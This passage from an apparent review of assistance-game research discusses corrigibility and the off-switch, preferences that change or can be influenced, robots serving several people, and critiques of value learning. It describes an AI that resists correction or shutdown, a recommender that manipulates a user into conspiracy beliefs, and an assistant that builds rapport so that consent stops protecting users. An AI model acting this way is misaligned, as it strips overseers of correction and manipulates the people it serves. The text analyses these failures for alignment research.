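Yudkowsky replies that the robot will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that by then, under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write down, the average of its remaining hypotheses will be very far from what people want. If someone did find the right rule, the AI wouldn't need correcting, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so a small mistake in the rule would be permanent.

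The blog post concludes that they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it makes Russell's second point weaker than it sounds. He measures closeness by how well people end up, so a reward function that is 99.9% right in his sense is harmless by definition. But a designer can only try to get the parameters nearly right, and small errors in them can leave people much worse off.

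Russell's first point is stronger. In the drinks example, the robot ignores the switch because none of its hypotheses includes the person minding being ignored. If it thought that ignoring them would make things worse for them by more than 3, staying on would be worth less than 7 and it would let them switch it off. A broad enough prior would include people who value having the final say. But somebody has to include that possibility, and Milli and colleagues' robot with the missing feature shows what can happen if nobody does.

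### People who change

The robot may also make a more basic mistake by considering only hypotheses in which the person has a single, fixed reward function, when the person doesn't have one.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* deals with the mildest case, in which people's choices change because they are still finding out what they like. Someone might try several ways of arranging their desk while their underlying preference stays the same, and the robot can help them discover it.

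If wishes change, the guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved still holds, as long as the changes don't depend on what the assistant does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that real wishes often do depend on it. In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that raises it by 100. A system that adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at the time will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. He ends up satisfied, though the change would have appalled him beforehand.

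Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the AI should use, and find a fault in each.

| What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person feels it at each moment | It makes people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it works by then |
| Reward as the person judges it at the start | It holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
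| Reward as judged by the selves they would have become without the AI | It can't help them to become anything better |
| Reward at each moment, without changing how they would have developed | Often it can do nothing at all |
| Reward from the next step only | It serves clickbait that people soon regret |
| Reward under one "correct" reward function | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
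| Only what all their possible selves would prefer to inaction | Often it can do nothing at all |

An AI that relies on the person's judgement at the start gains nothing from changing that judgement, but it can still do harm. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there permanently, even though he was miserable.

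The last row, their own proposal, allows the AI to influence people, as a good teacher or therapist does, but only if every version of the person would agree that the result was better than having no AI. In Bob's case, no influence passes that test.

### More than one person

A robot that serves several people faces another form of this difficulty. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot tries to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, such as the total, but each person wants the best outcome for themselves. The game is no longer fully cooperative, so people may have a reason to mislead the robot.

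If an office is split between coffee and tea, and a robot will make whichever drink it sees people make most often, someone who loves cocoa but prefers tea to coffee should make tea in front of it. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that this kind of strategic behavior is very hard to prevent. When the demonstrations themselves matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, at least one person will lack a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless a deterministic robot limits itself to two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

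In a test of the incentive to demonstrate honestly, two simulated people each showed a robot one route on a grid, and the robot learned a single reward function from both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two liked similar things, but did better with a route that misrepresented their own preferences when the two liked different things.

Honest choices aren't enough either when the robot serves a group, though with one person it would only need to know their favourite. Suppose three people each have one unit of value to divide between coffee and tea. Two of them give 0.51 to coffee and 0.49 to tea, and the third gives everything to tea. If each makes their favourite, the robot sees two coffees and one tea. Coffee for everyone is worth 0.34 per person and tea is worth 0.66, so a robot that follows the majority loses 0.32 per person in every round. But it can't safely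 choose tea, because it would have seen the same drinks if the two coffee makers cared only about coffee, and then coffee would be the better choice.

Fickinger and colleagues find a partial remedy in making people receive what they choose during demonstrations, so a cocoa lover who chooses tea has to drink it. If cocoa is worth 0.6 to them and tea 0.4, they lose 0.2 with each misleading cup, while influencing the robot's choice of one later drink can gain them at most 0.6. After more than three such cups, they have lost more than they could gain by misleading the robot. This works less well for a robot that will make drinks for years, because people have far more to gain by misleading it and the demonstrations would have to last correspondingly longer.

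They also describe a robot that gets people to reveal more than their favourite by carrying out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. In the worst case, the best possible total is still larger than this robot's by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

### Is there a reward function to find?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games rest on a mistake about what human values are. A robot in such a game must assume that a person has a utility function, even if it is unsure which one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. If so, there are no correct weights for the robot to discover, even with better data.

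Spizzirri combines this with two other problems. One is Hume's gap between *is* and *ought*, which Armstrong and Mindermann also invoke. The other is that capable systems change the world that people's values were formed in. For example, an assistant may learn to get a user's consent before it does anything important. If it also learns that trusting users are easier to help, it may build a rapport that leads them to agree to things they would once have refused, so that their consent no longer protects them.

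Spizzirri grants that Russell's approach is a real improvement on a fixed target but says it doesn't go far enough. Spizzirri wants systems that keep developing their values, and the concepts in which they express them, through contact with people. Nobody has built such a system, and Spizzirri admits that it could drift or be manipulated. It would also face the problem Carroll and colleagues describe, because it would learn its values from people it was changing.

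The criticism of the hypothesis space is correct for the original CIRL game, but the approach doesn't require a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues' robots keep several. Spizzirri anticipates this response and argues that the robot must still act. It will then have to weigh the values against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or hand the decision back to a person, and people can't make every decision for it.

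The best answer is to accept that there may be no optimal choice and ask whether the robot can still make acceptable ones. Carroll and colleagues take this view and are cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes are muddled or changing, usually without doing anything the friend would object to, and without a theory of which version of the friend to serve. Groups hold elections even though every voting system has serious faults. A robot could likewise act alone where the person's values agree or little is at stake, and leave the person the few decisions where important values conflict. The person could keep up with those decisions, as long as the robot can identify them.
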